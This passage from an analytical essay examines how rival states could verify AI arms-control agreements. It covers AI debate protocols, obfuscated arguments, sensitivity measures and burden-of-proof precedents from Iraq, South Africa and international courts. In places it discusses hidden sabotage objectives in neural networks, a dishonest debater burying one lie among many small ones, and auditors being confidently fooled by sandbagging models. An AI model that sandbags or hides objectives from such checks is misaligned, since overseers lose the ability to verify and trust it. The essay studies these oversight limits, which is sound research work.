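Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. With ρ = 4, a 1 per cent chance of error in each subclaim can produce at most a 4 per cent chance of error in the conclusion.

A chain of 100 steps in which every step must hold is much less stable. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which, so the conclusion is certainly false and each step has a 99 per cent chance of being true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point out on any step. When the prover picks a step and the judge confirms it, the prover gains 0.01, whereas the honest prover with a stable argument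 in the small case above gained at least 0.0625.

An honest estimator would give a false chain of 100 steps, with one hidden error, the same numbers as an honest chain. Checking one step doesn't help the judge much either, because 99 of the false chain's 100 steps are true. A scoring rule that rewarded the honest chain would come close to rewarding the obfuscated one too.

The states could set ρ to 100 so that the chain counted as stable. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff would then be 1/100², or 0.0001, which would take a great many debates to distinguish from zero.

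Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can fail to judge a claim correctly even when both debaters know the answer. Their proof relies on stability to prevent the estimator from hiding one large lie among many small ones. In 2025, they left open whether a better protocol could work without stability.

They also suggest making unstable arguments stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. If each piece is wrong now and then, but for unrelated reasons, the vote will seldom be wrong. However, the protocol can't check that the pieces are independent, and if they aren't, soundness can fail too. To show that a network has no sabotage objective, an inspected state might offer its training records, measurements of the network's internals and tests in simulated control rooms as separate evidence. All three would come from the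 same government, and if it had supplied a substitute network, the measurements and the tests would both be wrong.

### A test for fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that is simpler to run and covers the same class of problems. The claimant splits its claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. The challenger first tests whether the conclusion depends too heavily on individual answers. If it does, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, the judge checks the claimant's final answer.

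In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. The claimant says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the claimant must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random has about a 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

Now suppose the claimant says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single false answer would reverse the result, and checking one of the 50 at random would catch it only 2 per cent of the time. The challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the protocol, the challenger can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the claimant then loses even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

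The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions. The challenger picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its answer's weight in that total.

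With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

If the claimant's conclusion is false, correcting all the claimant's false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so random checking gives the challenger at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer. The same ρ measures stability in prover-estimator debate, where an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

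The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 (1 in 4³) chance of catching a lie. About 300 runs would catch it 99 per cent of the time, with the judge answering one question per run. Checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, questions. If all 99 subclaims had to be true at each level, the sensitivity would be 99, and random checking would be no better than checking everything.

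Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can avoid this if it treats the judge as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask for the judge's answers but cannot see how the judge reaches them. To be right with probability 1 − *e*, the judge needs at least (1 − 2*e*)ρᵈ answers to separate questions, even with an honest challenger helping and the whole argument in view. For 95 per cent accuracy on a three-level argument, that is at least 58 answers if the sensitivity is 4 and at least 873,270 if it is 99. This answers the question that Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open, at least for black-box judges. A protocol that uses such a judge must either check nearly everything or reject true claims that rest on very fragile arguments.

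Research on verification without a second debater has found the same limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single prover because they doubt that two equally able rivals, one of them truthful, will always be available. The prover convinces the verifier through a series of cryptographic checks. Their main method works if the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the judge's answers, because the verifier can then check only a sample of them. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every problem, because if the conclusion depended on every answer, the verifier would have to check them all.

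The sensitivity-based protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each individual question, and the challenger can use the same method whatever the claimant does. In prover-estimator debate, the probabilities that let the estimator win depend on the prover's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist, but their proof uses a calculation that nobody can carry out, because each step requires already knowing the truth.

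### Proving absence and proving presence

The following derivation applies the definition in section 3.3 of Li and colleagues' paper to a neural network. The paper doesn't discuss arms control, so anyone drafting an agreement should check the derivation against that definition.

If the network is divided into *q* components and the inspected state claims that all of them are clean, a single dirty component would reverse the conclusion. Each component is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is *q*. Li and colleagues give the same value for any claim that requires all its parts to be true. With 99 components, checking one at random has a 1/99 chance of finding a single hidden violation.

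Next, suppose the inspecting state claims that component 17 violates the agreement and the other 98 are clean. Only finding component 17 clean can reverse the conclusion that the network violates the agreement. Component 17 gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, so the sensitivity is 1. The judge checks component 17 and is certain to discover if the accusation is false.

Compliance is thus much harder to argue stably than violation, and the difference grows with the size of the network. This is an instance of the difficulty of proving a negative. If the agreement capped sensitivity at 4, an inspected state that argued component by component would lose before the judge examined any component, even if all 99 were free of violations.

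Some accusations are more complex. To show a sabotage objective, the inspecting state may have to establish that a pattern responds to its own electricity grid, that the pattern causes harmful behaviour, and that ordinary engineering text does not explain the pattern. All three must be true, so the sensitivity is 3. A violation may also be spread over many components that each look fine alone, which leaves the inspecting state with no single component to name. The inspected state also can't prove that the network complies just by showing that every component is clean.

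An agreement can make compliance easier to argue by tolerating a limited amount of forbidden behaviour. Suppose it lists 1,000 test scenarios and defines a violation as forbidden behaviour in more than 100 of them. If an inspected state claims a perfect record but its network is in violation, the state must be lying about at least 101 scenarios. The sensitivity falls from 1,000 to 1,000/101, or about 10, which makes random checks practical. But a network that sabotages power stations in 100 scenarios would comply, and so would one that sabotages them only after a single secret signal. This kind of definition may suit a limit on a general capability, where a few successes matter little, but it is a poor fit for a ban on a hidden objective.

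The table sets out what each protocol does when neither side can locate a flaw in the claim.

| Protocol | Default | Inspected state claims compliance | Inspecting state claims a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | The claim stands | Network cleared | Violation found |
| Prover-estimator debate | The claim falls | Network not cleared | Violation not found |
| Sensitivity-based debate | The claim falls if it is too sensitive, and otherwise stands after enough random checks | Usually not cleared | Violation found, if the evidence against the named component passes the checks |

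A claim's defeat in a debate doesn't prove its opposite. Two states could therefore hold two prover-estimator debates about the same network, with the inspected state arguing for compliance in one and the inspecting state arguing for a violation in the other. If both claims were defeated, the question would be unresolved, and the agreement could set a default verdict for that outcome. A pair of recursive debates would work less well, because the judge might accept both claims and so find that the network both complies and doesn't.

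### What does not carry over to states

The theorems describe two AI systems that one developer trains and scores. Rival states would meet few of the conditions.

Prover-estimator debate needs debaters of similar ability. The soundness proof allows the estimator to consult the prover's model at every step of its calculation. In the discussion of his and Brown-Cohen's account, Irving wrote that the guarantee fails if the prover is a very different or stronger model, because it can then steer the argument in ways the estimator can't defend against. He thought any such result requires the estimator to know what the prover knows. But two governments would build their interpreters separately and keep them secret, and the inspected state would know far more about its own network than the other would.

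The sensitivity-based protocol is less exposed to this problem because the challenger needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. But both sides must already have agreed on a rule for combining the answers about the parts into an answer about the whole. For the 99 papers, the rule is a majority vote. Nobody has a comparable rule for determining from a neural network's components whether it has a forbidden objective, and two hostile states could argue about any proposed rule for as long as they could argue about the network itself.

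All these protocols also treat the judge's answer at the bottom as the truth, so even rare mistakes matter when the check is repeated many times. If the judge wrongly contradicts an honest claimant on 1 question in 100, the claimant will get through 300 independent runs without a contradiction only about 5 per cent of the time. A protocol could allow a few contradictions, but with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a lying claimant may be caught in only 1 run in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Distinguishing that rate from the judge's 1 per cent error rate would take thousands more runs. A consistently biased judge is a worse problem, because repetition doesn't average the bias out. Irving acknowledged that systematic human error could defeat debate in this way.

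Prover-estimator debate also depends on training. It rewards honesty because the developer runs many debates and adjusts both models after each batch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on debate, relies on training that continues while the system is in use and on low-stakes settings. States, however, would be deciding about a handful of networks, and one missed violation might be a disaster. Each state could train its interpreter at home on networks with planted flaws, but not against the rival's real interpreter.

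Even with training, models may not learn to respond to the protocol's incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger AI system as judge. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models did little better. In one debate printed in the paper, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent.

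Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to accept on this evidence, because their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the debates were shallow, both of which they name as limitations. They also never tested obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that a correct scoring rule doesn't by itself produce honest debaters, but it provides little evidence about the much larger models a state would use.

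The scoring rule assumes a zero-sum contest, in which one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. Governments' interests are not so neatly opposed. Both may lose if a false accusation destroys the agreement, and either may care about something other than the verdict. An inspected state could decide it would rather lose a debate than answer a question about a military system, and tell its interpreter to stop at that point.

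## Choosing which state must prove its case

A debate protocol settles what happens to a claim that nobody can refute, but the two states still have to decide which of them must make the claim. They could require the inspecting state to prove a violation or the inspected state to prove compliance. They could also start with the burden on the inspecting state and shift it to the inspected state once there is a credible case to answer. Here "burden" alone means the burden of persuasion.

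The precedents for assigning a burden of proof come from international courts and arms control, the general theory comes mostly from economics, and neither was developed with neural networks in mind.

### The inspecting state proves a violation

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, generally expects whoever asserts a fact to prove it. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained that a mill on the Uruguayan bank was polluting a river the two countries share. Argentina argued that their treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to show that the mill was harmless. The Court replied that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It still expected Uruguay to supply evidence it held.

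Argentina lost its pollution claim for lack of proof, but it won its claim that Uruguay had authorised the mill without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. An AI agreement could likewise make disclosure a separate duty, so that failing to hand over a record is a breach even if nobody shows that the network is dangerous.

The Court relaxes its rule when the accuser would have to prove that something did not happen. In another 2010 case, *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo*, Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled a Guinean businessman without the safeguards the law required. The Court thought that a government that had followed its procedures could usually produce the paperwork, whereas the accuser could hardly document an omission. But it would not treat every missing document as proof of a breach, because not all duties normally leave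 a written record.

For a neural network, this exception supports assigning the burden of proof differently for different questions. It is fair to ask the inspected state to show that it ran the tests it promised, since they should leave logs. But asking it to show that the network has no sabotage objective would require it to prove a negative.

Arms control is a looser precedent. Under the bilateral nuclear treaties, inspectors could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". A state did not need to be certified as compliant after each visit, and it stayed in good standing unless the other government made a case against it. But that government also judged compliance, so the treaties provide no evidence of what happens when an accuser has to convince someone else.

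Ifft notes that international bodies will sometimes act as witnesses for the defence, because they may be able to report that they found no evidence of a particular alleged breach. When the inspecting state has the burden of proof, such a report is enough to end the case, even though it falls far short of certifying compliance.

The main attraction of this rule is that it requires the easier kind of proof. As the previous section's calculation showed, an accusation against one named component can be far less fragile than a claim that every component is clean. The rule also stops a government from forcing its rival into an expensive defence just by voicing a suspicion. The drawback is that the inspecting state must prove its case using evidence that its rival largely controls, and perhaps expose an intelligence source to do it. Auditors in the experiments described earlier often missed planted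 flaws, and under this rule every such failure would be a missed violation.

### Iraq and the duty to prove disarmament

The best-known attempt to make a state prove its compliance began after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons material and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq then had to let international inspectors remove the forbidden items or supervise their destruction. The ban on its exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Any one of the five permanent members could keep the ban in place by blocking that agreement.

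In *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, Duelfer writes that the burden of proof was explicitly on Iraq. He had been deputy head of UNSCOM, the UN commission that carried out the inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors were supposed to check whether Iraq's declarations accounted for everything, not to work out what Iraq still had.

Iraq made the checking much harder in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying weapons without the supervision the resolution required. It later told the inspectors that it had no documents to prove this. Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000) that UNSCOM could confirm that Iraq had destroyed a great deal but not that it had destroyed everything. If Iraq was telling the truth, it had destroyed its best evidence of disarmament along with the weapons.

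Ritter's account of mustard gas shells shows how this worked. Iraq declared 13,500 shells, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 12,747. Iraq said wartime bombing had destroyed the remaining 753. Inspectors found no debris from such shells at the main storage site, but they found four intact ones lying on the ground elsewhere, with the gas still potent. Ritter thought a few hundred shells had little military value, since a serious attack would need thousands. But Iraq had to account for every weapon, so the 753 shells were still a reason not to clear it.

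The inspectors had good reason to be strict. Until mid-1995, Iraq denied having any biological weapons programme. That spring, Duelfer writes, some Council members were pressing for progress, and UNSCOM's head gave them a report that left out some of his experts' doubts. Iraq then admitted to a programme, which it said was modest and had never put its agents into weapons. A few weeks later, the man who had run Iraq's weapons programmes defected, and Iraq admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents. UNSCOM destroyed the main production plant in 1996. If sanctions had been due to end unless somebody proved a violation, Iraq might have escaped them with that plant intact.

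Meanwhile, the burden of proof was shifting even though the text had not changed. Sanctions were hurting Iraqi civilians, and Council members began to ask whether resolving the remaining questions justified the harm. In Duelfer's view, Iraq had originally had to remove the inspectors' doubts, but now the inspectors had to justify them. The Secretary-General made this worse by mediating between the two as equals. Inspections stopped in December 1998 and did not resume for almost four years.

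In November 2002 the Council tried again and unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives the full text. The Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to produce an accurate, full and complete declaration of its programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Squassoni (2003) says in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, that governments disagreed about whether an omission alone was enough.

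Iraq delivered some 12,000 pages, most of them reprints, according to *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), which Blix presented to the Council that January. Blix led UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, and he listed what was still missing. Iraq claimed to have used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. A table listing 650 kilograms of imported material for growing bacteria had disappeared from a resubmitted document, and somebody had renumbered the pages. Inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews, and none would speak without an Iraqi official present.

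Iraq's representatives said that without evidence against them they should have the benefit of the doubt. Two months earlier, *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof* in the *Los Angeles Times* had reported that the inspectors would assume Iraq had the weapons unless it could show otherwise. Blix rejected both positions. He told the Council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that weapons existed nor that they didn't, and that "presumptions do not solve the problem". But the Council had already decided that doubt would count against Iraq, so Iraq stayed under sanctions if the inspectors stayed neutral.

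By mid-February, after more than 400 inspections, inspectors had found only a few empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). They eventually carried out about 750 inspections at 550 sites. Squassoni lists other finds, including two aerial bombs, undeclared drones and about 2,000 pages on uranium enrichment in a scientist's home. Iraq had also tested its Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 kilometres, over the 150-kilometre limit. On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq had accepted the missile's destruction and was cooperating faster, but the Council was still split between members who wanted more time and others who thought Iraq had not decided to comply (United Nations, 2003).

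American and British forces attacked on 19 March without a Council vote on a new resolution declaring Iraq in breach. A draft from the two governments, which CBS News published, accused Iraq of false statements, omissions and a failure to cooperate. Under Resolution 1441, none of those charges depended on finding a weapon.

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles, only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, as Iraq had said. Duelfer, who led the group by then, told the US Senate that Iraq had also got rid of its biological stockpile and its nuclear weapons programme after the Gulf War, according to *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* in *Arms Control Today*.

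Iraq still hadn't complied with everything. It had lied in its declarations for years, destroyed weapons without supervision and built a missile that flew farther than allowed.

*Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the same group's findings, concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended. But the most important question in 2003 was whether Iraq still had stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq truthfully said it did not, but could not prove it.

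### Why South Africa was believed

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them in secret, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the world about the weapons in 1993. Like Iraq, it had disarmed without inspectors watching, and it had also destroyed many of its weapon design documents. Blix reminded the Council that South Africa, unlike Iraq, then welcomed inspection as a way to create confidence. *After Non-Detection, What?* (Friend, 2003), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that South Africa supported its claims with extensive documents and evidence at the sites.

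A state can therefore meet a burden of proving disarmament if it wants to be believed and has kept the right records. This test is less demanding than it sounds. Squassoni notes that many believe South Africa's government gave up its weapons because it saw that regime change was inevitable, so it had little reason to hide anything.

South Africa also had to account for a material that can be weighed, so inspectors could compare the amount of enriched uranium its plants should have produced with the amount it presented. A neural network's training records don't allow this kind of comparison. Even if they list every example the network saw, inspectors can't add up those examples to calculate how much of a sabotage objective the weights should contain.

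### What the burden rule got wrong in Iraq

The rule that made Iraq prove a negative was partly to blame for the 2003 war, but bad intelligence and political decisions were separate causes.

The rule kept sanctions in place after the stockpiles were gone, because Iraq could not document what it had destroyed. It also made it easy to treat "unaccounted for" as "hidden". Blix cautioned that the open questions did not show that weapons remained, but governments that already believed Iraq had weapons could read those questions as a list of what it still held.

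The intelligence failure was different, because the United States and Britain claimed to know that Iraq had the weapons rather than relying on doubt. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said in November 2002 that he had no doubt Iraq had them. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer later explained that American analysts had few sources inside Iraq and little direct knowledge to check their judgments against. Ifft writes that the United States promised the inspectors incriminating information and failed to deliver it, either because it released only part of what it had or because the information did not exist. If the burden had been on the accusers, they would have presented the same mistaken claims.

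Squassoni suggests that judgments of Iraq's compliance may have depended less on thresholds of evidence than on what governments already thought of inspections. Almost all the inspectors' finds could have counted as non-compliance, but some Council members seemed unwilling to apply such a low threshold when the consequence was war. Resolution 1441 sent reports of a breach back to the Council for assessment, so an unresolved case did not automatically lead to invasion. France welcomed the removal of any automatic use of force, while the United States said that nothing in the text stopped a state from acting to enforce UN resolutions.

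A different rule on the burden of proof might well have ended the sanctions earlier. It probably would not have prevented the war, since the two governments that fought it went ahead without convincing most of the Council.

Ritter had proposed a less drastic change in 2000. Iraq would have had to show that it had no meaningful capacity to make or use the weapons, rather than account for every shell, and inspectors would have kept monitoring its factories. The inspected state would still carry the burden of proof, but an honest state might be able to meet it. The later findings on Iraq's stockpiles support his judgment, though his plan depended on inspectors staying in the country.

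### Moving the burden when there is a case to answer

Friend asked whether a state whose behaviour is seriously ambiguous should have to prove a negative, or at least meet a higher standard than others. He thought Iran and North Korea were already being treated this way, case by case. The World Trade Organization, which settles trade disputes between its members, has a formal rule of this kind.

In 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on *United States — Wool Shirts and Blouses*, in which India challenged an American limit on imports of Indian clothing. It held that the party making a claim, whether complaining or defending, must first establish a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to raise a presumption that the claim is true. The other side then loses unless it rebuts the presumption. India made its case, and the United States failed to rebut it. The Appellate Body declined to say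 how much evidence is enough, because that varies with the rule and the facts.

An AI agreement that copies this rule by saying only that "the burden shifts" could leave two governments arguing about which of two rules they had signed. Under the first, a credible case obliges the defender to respond, but the complainant still loses if the judge finds the two sides exactly balanced. A WTO panel took this view in 1999 when it considered Section 301, an American trade law, and said that the defender should get the benefit of the doubt in a tie. Under the second, stricter rule, the defender would have to respond and would also lose a tie.

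The International Court of Justice faced a related problem in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 mines badly damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania controlled the coast where any evidence would be.

The Court refused to shift the burden in its 1949 judgment. Control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines. But because such control often makes direct proof impossible, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts concluded that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there. The Court inferred from this that Albania must have known about the mines, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

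*Corfu Channel* thus offers a fourth possibility: leaving the burden where it is but making it easier to meet. This differs from an adverse inference, a finding drawn from a party's failure to produce evidence, because the Court reasoned from facts that others could establish. The reasoning only worked because a lookout on the coast could see a minelayer, and owning a neural network does not give anyone a similar view of its objectives.

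### Who can prove it, and at what cost

Economists have asked which party should bear the burden of proof if the aim is to reach accurate verdicts cheaply. Their models are about private parties in court, but the reasoning is general enough to try applying to states.

Hyun Song Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) considers a decision-maker who relies on two opposing parties for evidence and doesn't know how much either has. Shin finds that the burden of proof should fall on the better-informed party. If that party had a good case, it could probably have proved it, so its failure to do so is evidence that its case is weak.

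A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. It assumes that neither state can fake a proof and that each produces one whenever it can. The inspecting state can prove 30 per cent of real violations. The table shows how likely a violation is when neither state has produced a proof.

| Share of compliant networks whose owners can prove it | Chance of a violation, if half of all networks violate | Chance of a violation, if one in ten violates |
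|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 28% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 44% | 8% |

In the top row, 50 of 100 networks violate. Of those 50, 35 escape proof, while only 10 of the 50 compliant networks remain uncleared. Violators are therefore 35 of the 45 unresolved cases, or 78 per cent. In the bottom row, 45 compliant networks remain uncleared, so the owner's failure to clear a network is slight evidence of innocence.

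The right-hand column shows that the starting odds matter too. If violations are rare, most unresolved cases involve compliant networks, even when compliance is usually easy to prove. The rivals are unlikely to agree on those odds, since each would presumably think its own record good and the other's doubtful.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, compares the cost of placing the burden on each side. In its basic model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and the side with the burden pays to present it only when it is favourable. The burden should therefore go to the side with the lower expected cost of presenting evidence, which depends on how much that side would pay and how often the evidence would favour it.

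Suppose it costs the inspecting state $10 million to prove that a network violates and the inspected state $1 million to prove that one complies. If 5 networks in 100 violate, putting the burden on the inspecting state costs 5 × $10 million, or $50 million, while putting it on the inspected state costs 95 × $1 million, or $95 million. The inspecting state should carry the burden even though its evidence is ten times as expensive, because it rarely needs to produce it. If more than 1 network in 11 violates, the inspected state should carry the burden instead.

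Proving that a military network complies would also expose secrets, which could matter far more than the money spent on experiments. That is a further reason not to make every compliant state prove its compliance. But the calculation includes only what states give up to produce evidence. It leaves out the harm from a wrong verdict, which might outweigh all of that if a violating network is dangerous enough.

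### A network that its owner may not understand

The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on the inspected state is that it has the evidence. With a neural network, the state has only some of the evidence.

The owner has the training data, the code, earlier versions of the network and the engineers who built it. A rival can't reconstruct these from outside, and the owner can supply them fairly easily if it has kept them and is willing to reveal them. But training can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and neither state can read the network's objective off its weights. With the same access and equally good interpreters, the two states might be about equally ignorant.

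According to RFE/RL, many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their own country had weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein was being deliberately ambiguous to deter Iran. Someone in Iraq could still have found out by inspecting the depots, but a government may have no comparable way to determine its own neural network's objective.

In Shin's model, the owner's training records would put the case in the top row of the table only if they let a compliant owner prove compliance most of the time. If the records don't settle what the network learned, the case belongs nearer the bottom row, where the owner's failure to prove anything is almost no evidence of noncompliance. Hay and Spier's basic model has a different difficulty, because it assumes that somebody knows what the evidence shows. If nobody does, moving the burden only changes who loses and doesn't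 make an answer less expensive to get.

Which state should bear the burden therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. If it bans training a network on attacks against electricity grids, the dispute is about what the owner did, and the records are directly relevant. It is reasonable to ask the owner to prove that its records are complete and belong to the network under inspection. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that such records are useful, but records can be falsified, as Iraq's renumbered pages show.

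If the agreement bans a capability, the inspecting state can prove a violation by getting the network to perform the forbidden task in front of the judge. It therefore makes sense to leave the burden of proof on the inspecting state, provided it has enough access to the network to try.

A shifting burden helps most when the ban is on an objective, which is the hardest case. In the electricity grid example, suppose the inspecting state's interpreter finds a pattern in the neural network that responds to that state's own control systems. The interpreter then shows that strengthening the pattern makes the network sabotage a simulated power station, and the judge's technicians get the same result. The inspected state must now explain the pattern. That may still be difficult, but it is much easier than proving that a trillion weights contain no sabotage objective.

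The inspected state might honestly be unable to explain its network's behaviour. It would then lose on that point without having done anything wrong. This result still has some justification, because only the inspected state can retrain the network, remove the behaviour or switch the network off, while the inspecting state can only keep investigating.

An interpreter's confidence would be a poor test of whether a case is credible enough to shift the burden of proof. In the sandbagging game described earlier, a rule that shifted the burden at 90 per cent confidence would at first have required explanations for all three benign models but only one of the two sandbagging models. Requiring a specific experiment that the judge can repeat would be safer, although nobody has measured how often a compliant network would fail such an experiment.

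## Setting how much proof is enough

Whichever state has to prove its case, the agreement must also set how sure the judge has to be. A figure such as 90 per cent depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, so choosing it is not a purely technical decision.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the judge's probability that the network violates the agreement, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed violation. If the states treat the network as violating, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If they treat it as compliant, the expected cost is *pM*. Treating it as violating is therefore the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

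*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if the false accusation is nine times as bad as the missed violation, and falls to 10 per cent if the reverse is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the same rule for trials, where a court might use the 90 per cent threshold in a criminal case and 50 per cent in a civil one. It adds that 50 per cent always gives the fewest expected mistakes in total. A state that chooses any other threshold accepts more mistakes overall in exchange for fewer of the kind it considers worse.

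*F* includes the sanctions, the lost use of the network and the compliant state's reduced willingness to keep complying. *M* varies even more. Ifft sorts treaty violations into technical or unintentional ones, such as a missed deadline, ones that matter mainly for the political fuss they cause, and ones with military significance. A missing test log hardly warrants the same threshold as a network able to shut down a rival's electricity grid.

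The formula also shows how much a default verdict can change the standard of proof. In the first section's example, a 90 per cent standard for either finding left every case between 10 and 90 per cent unresolved. If an unresolved debate has the same consequences as a finding of violation, the real standard for imposing them is 10 per cent, not the 90 per cent in the text. The states have then in effect agreed that a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false accusation. If the default is compliance, the real standard is 90 per cent, and they have in effect agreed that a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation. Switching the default therefore changes the implied ratio of *M* to *F* by a factor of 81.

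### How suspicious an unresolved debate should be

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one network in ten violates the agreement. A debate over a violating network ends with a violation found 30 per cent of the time, unresolved 65 per cent and cleared 5 per cent. For a compliant network the figures are 1, 49 and 50 per cent. In 1,000 debates, the states would see these results:

| | Violation found | Unresolved | Cleared |
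|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violating networks | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| 900 compliant networks | 9 | 441 | 450 |

Of the 506 unresolved debates, 65 (about 12.8 per cent) concern violating networks. The judge started with a 10 per cent probability of a violation, so an unresolved debate raises it by less than three percentage points. The increase is small because debates about compliant networks also end unresolved about half the time.

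If a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold is 10 per cent and the default should be violation. That default would cause 441*F* of harm through false accusations, while clearing everyone would cause 65 × 9*F*, or 585*F*, through missed violations. If a missed violation is only four times as harmful, the threshold is 20 per cent and the default should be compliance, because the harm from missed violations falls to 260*F*. The default switches when *M* is about 6.8 times *F*. Two governments probably could not measure the harm of a false accusation precisely enough to know whether the ratio is above or below 6.8.

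Like the burden of proof, the default also depends on the starting odds. If one network in twenty violates, 6.5 per cent of unresolved cases involve violations, and the default should be compliance at either ratio. If one in five does, the figure is 25 per cent, and the default should be violation at either ratio. Two governments could therefore agree about the costs and still demand opposite defaults because one thinks violations are more likely.

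The starting odds also affect positive findings. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) gives an example in which evidence of a certain strength turns up in 10 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. With 100 cases of each kind, that evidence makes harm 67 per cent likely. With 20 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones, it makes harm only 29 per cent likely. In the table above, 9 of the 39 findings of violation are false, or 23 per cent, although a compliant state has only a 1 per cent chance of receiving one. A judge who claimed to be 90 per cent sure of each finding would be overconfident, perhaps because they forgot how rare violations are.

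The 12.8 per cent is an average, so the judge's probability might be 60 per cent in one unresolved debate and 11 per cent in another, yet a single default gives both the same verdict. The states could instead apply the threshold to the judge's probability in each debate, but then they would have to trust that probability, and the auditors in the sandbagging game were confidently wrong about several models.

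Another objection to a default of violation in this example is that the starting probability is already at the 10 per cent threshold, so the inspected state loses mostly because of how often networks in general violate. Legal philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that this can't be enough to convict him. A few scholars call that feeling a bias against statistics. Others say that a court shouldn't convict when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. Whoever is right, a government is unlikely to accept punishment based on a statistic about other networks, and here the statistic would be a guess.

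### Mistakes over many debates

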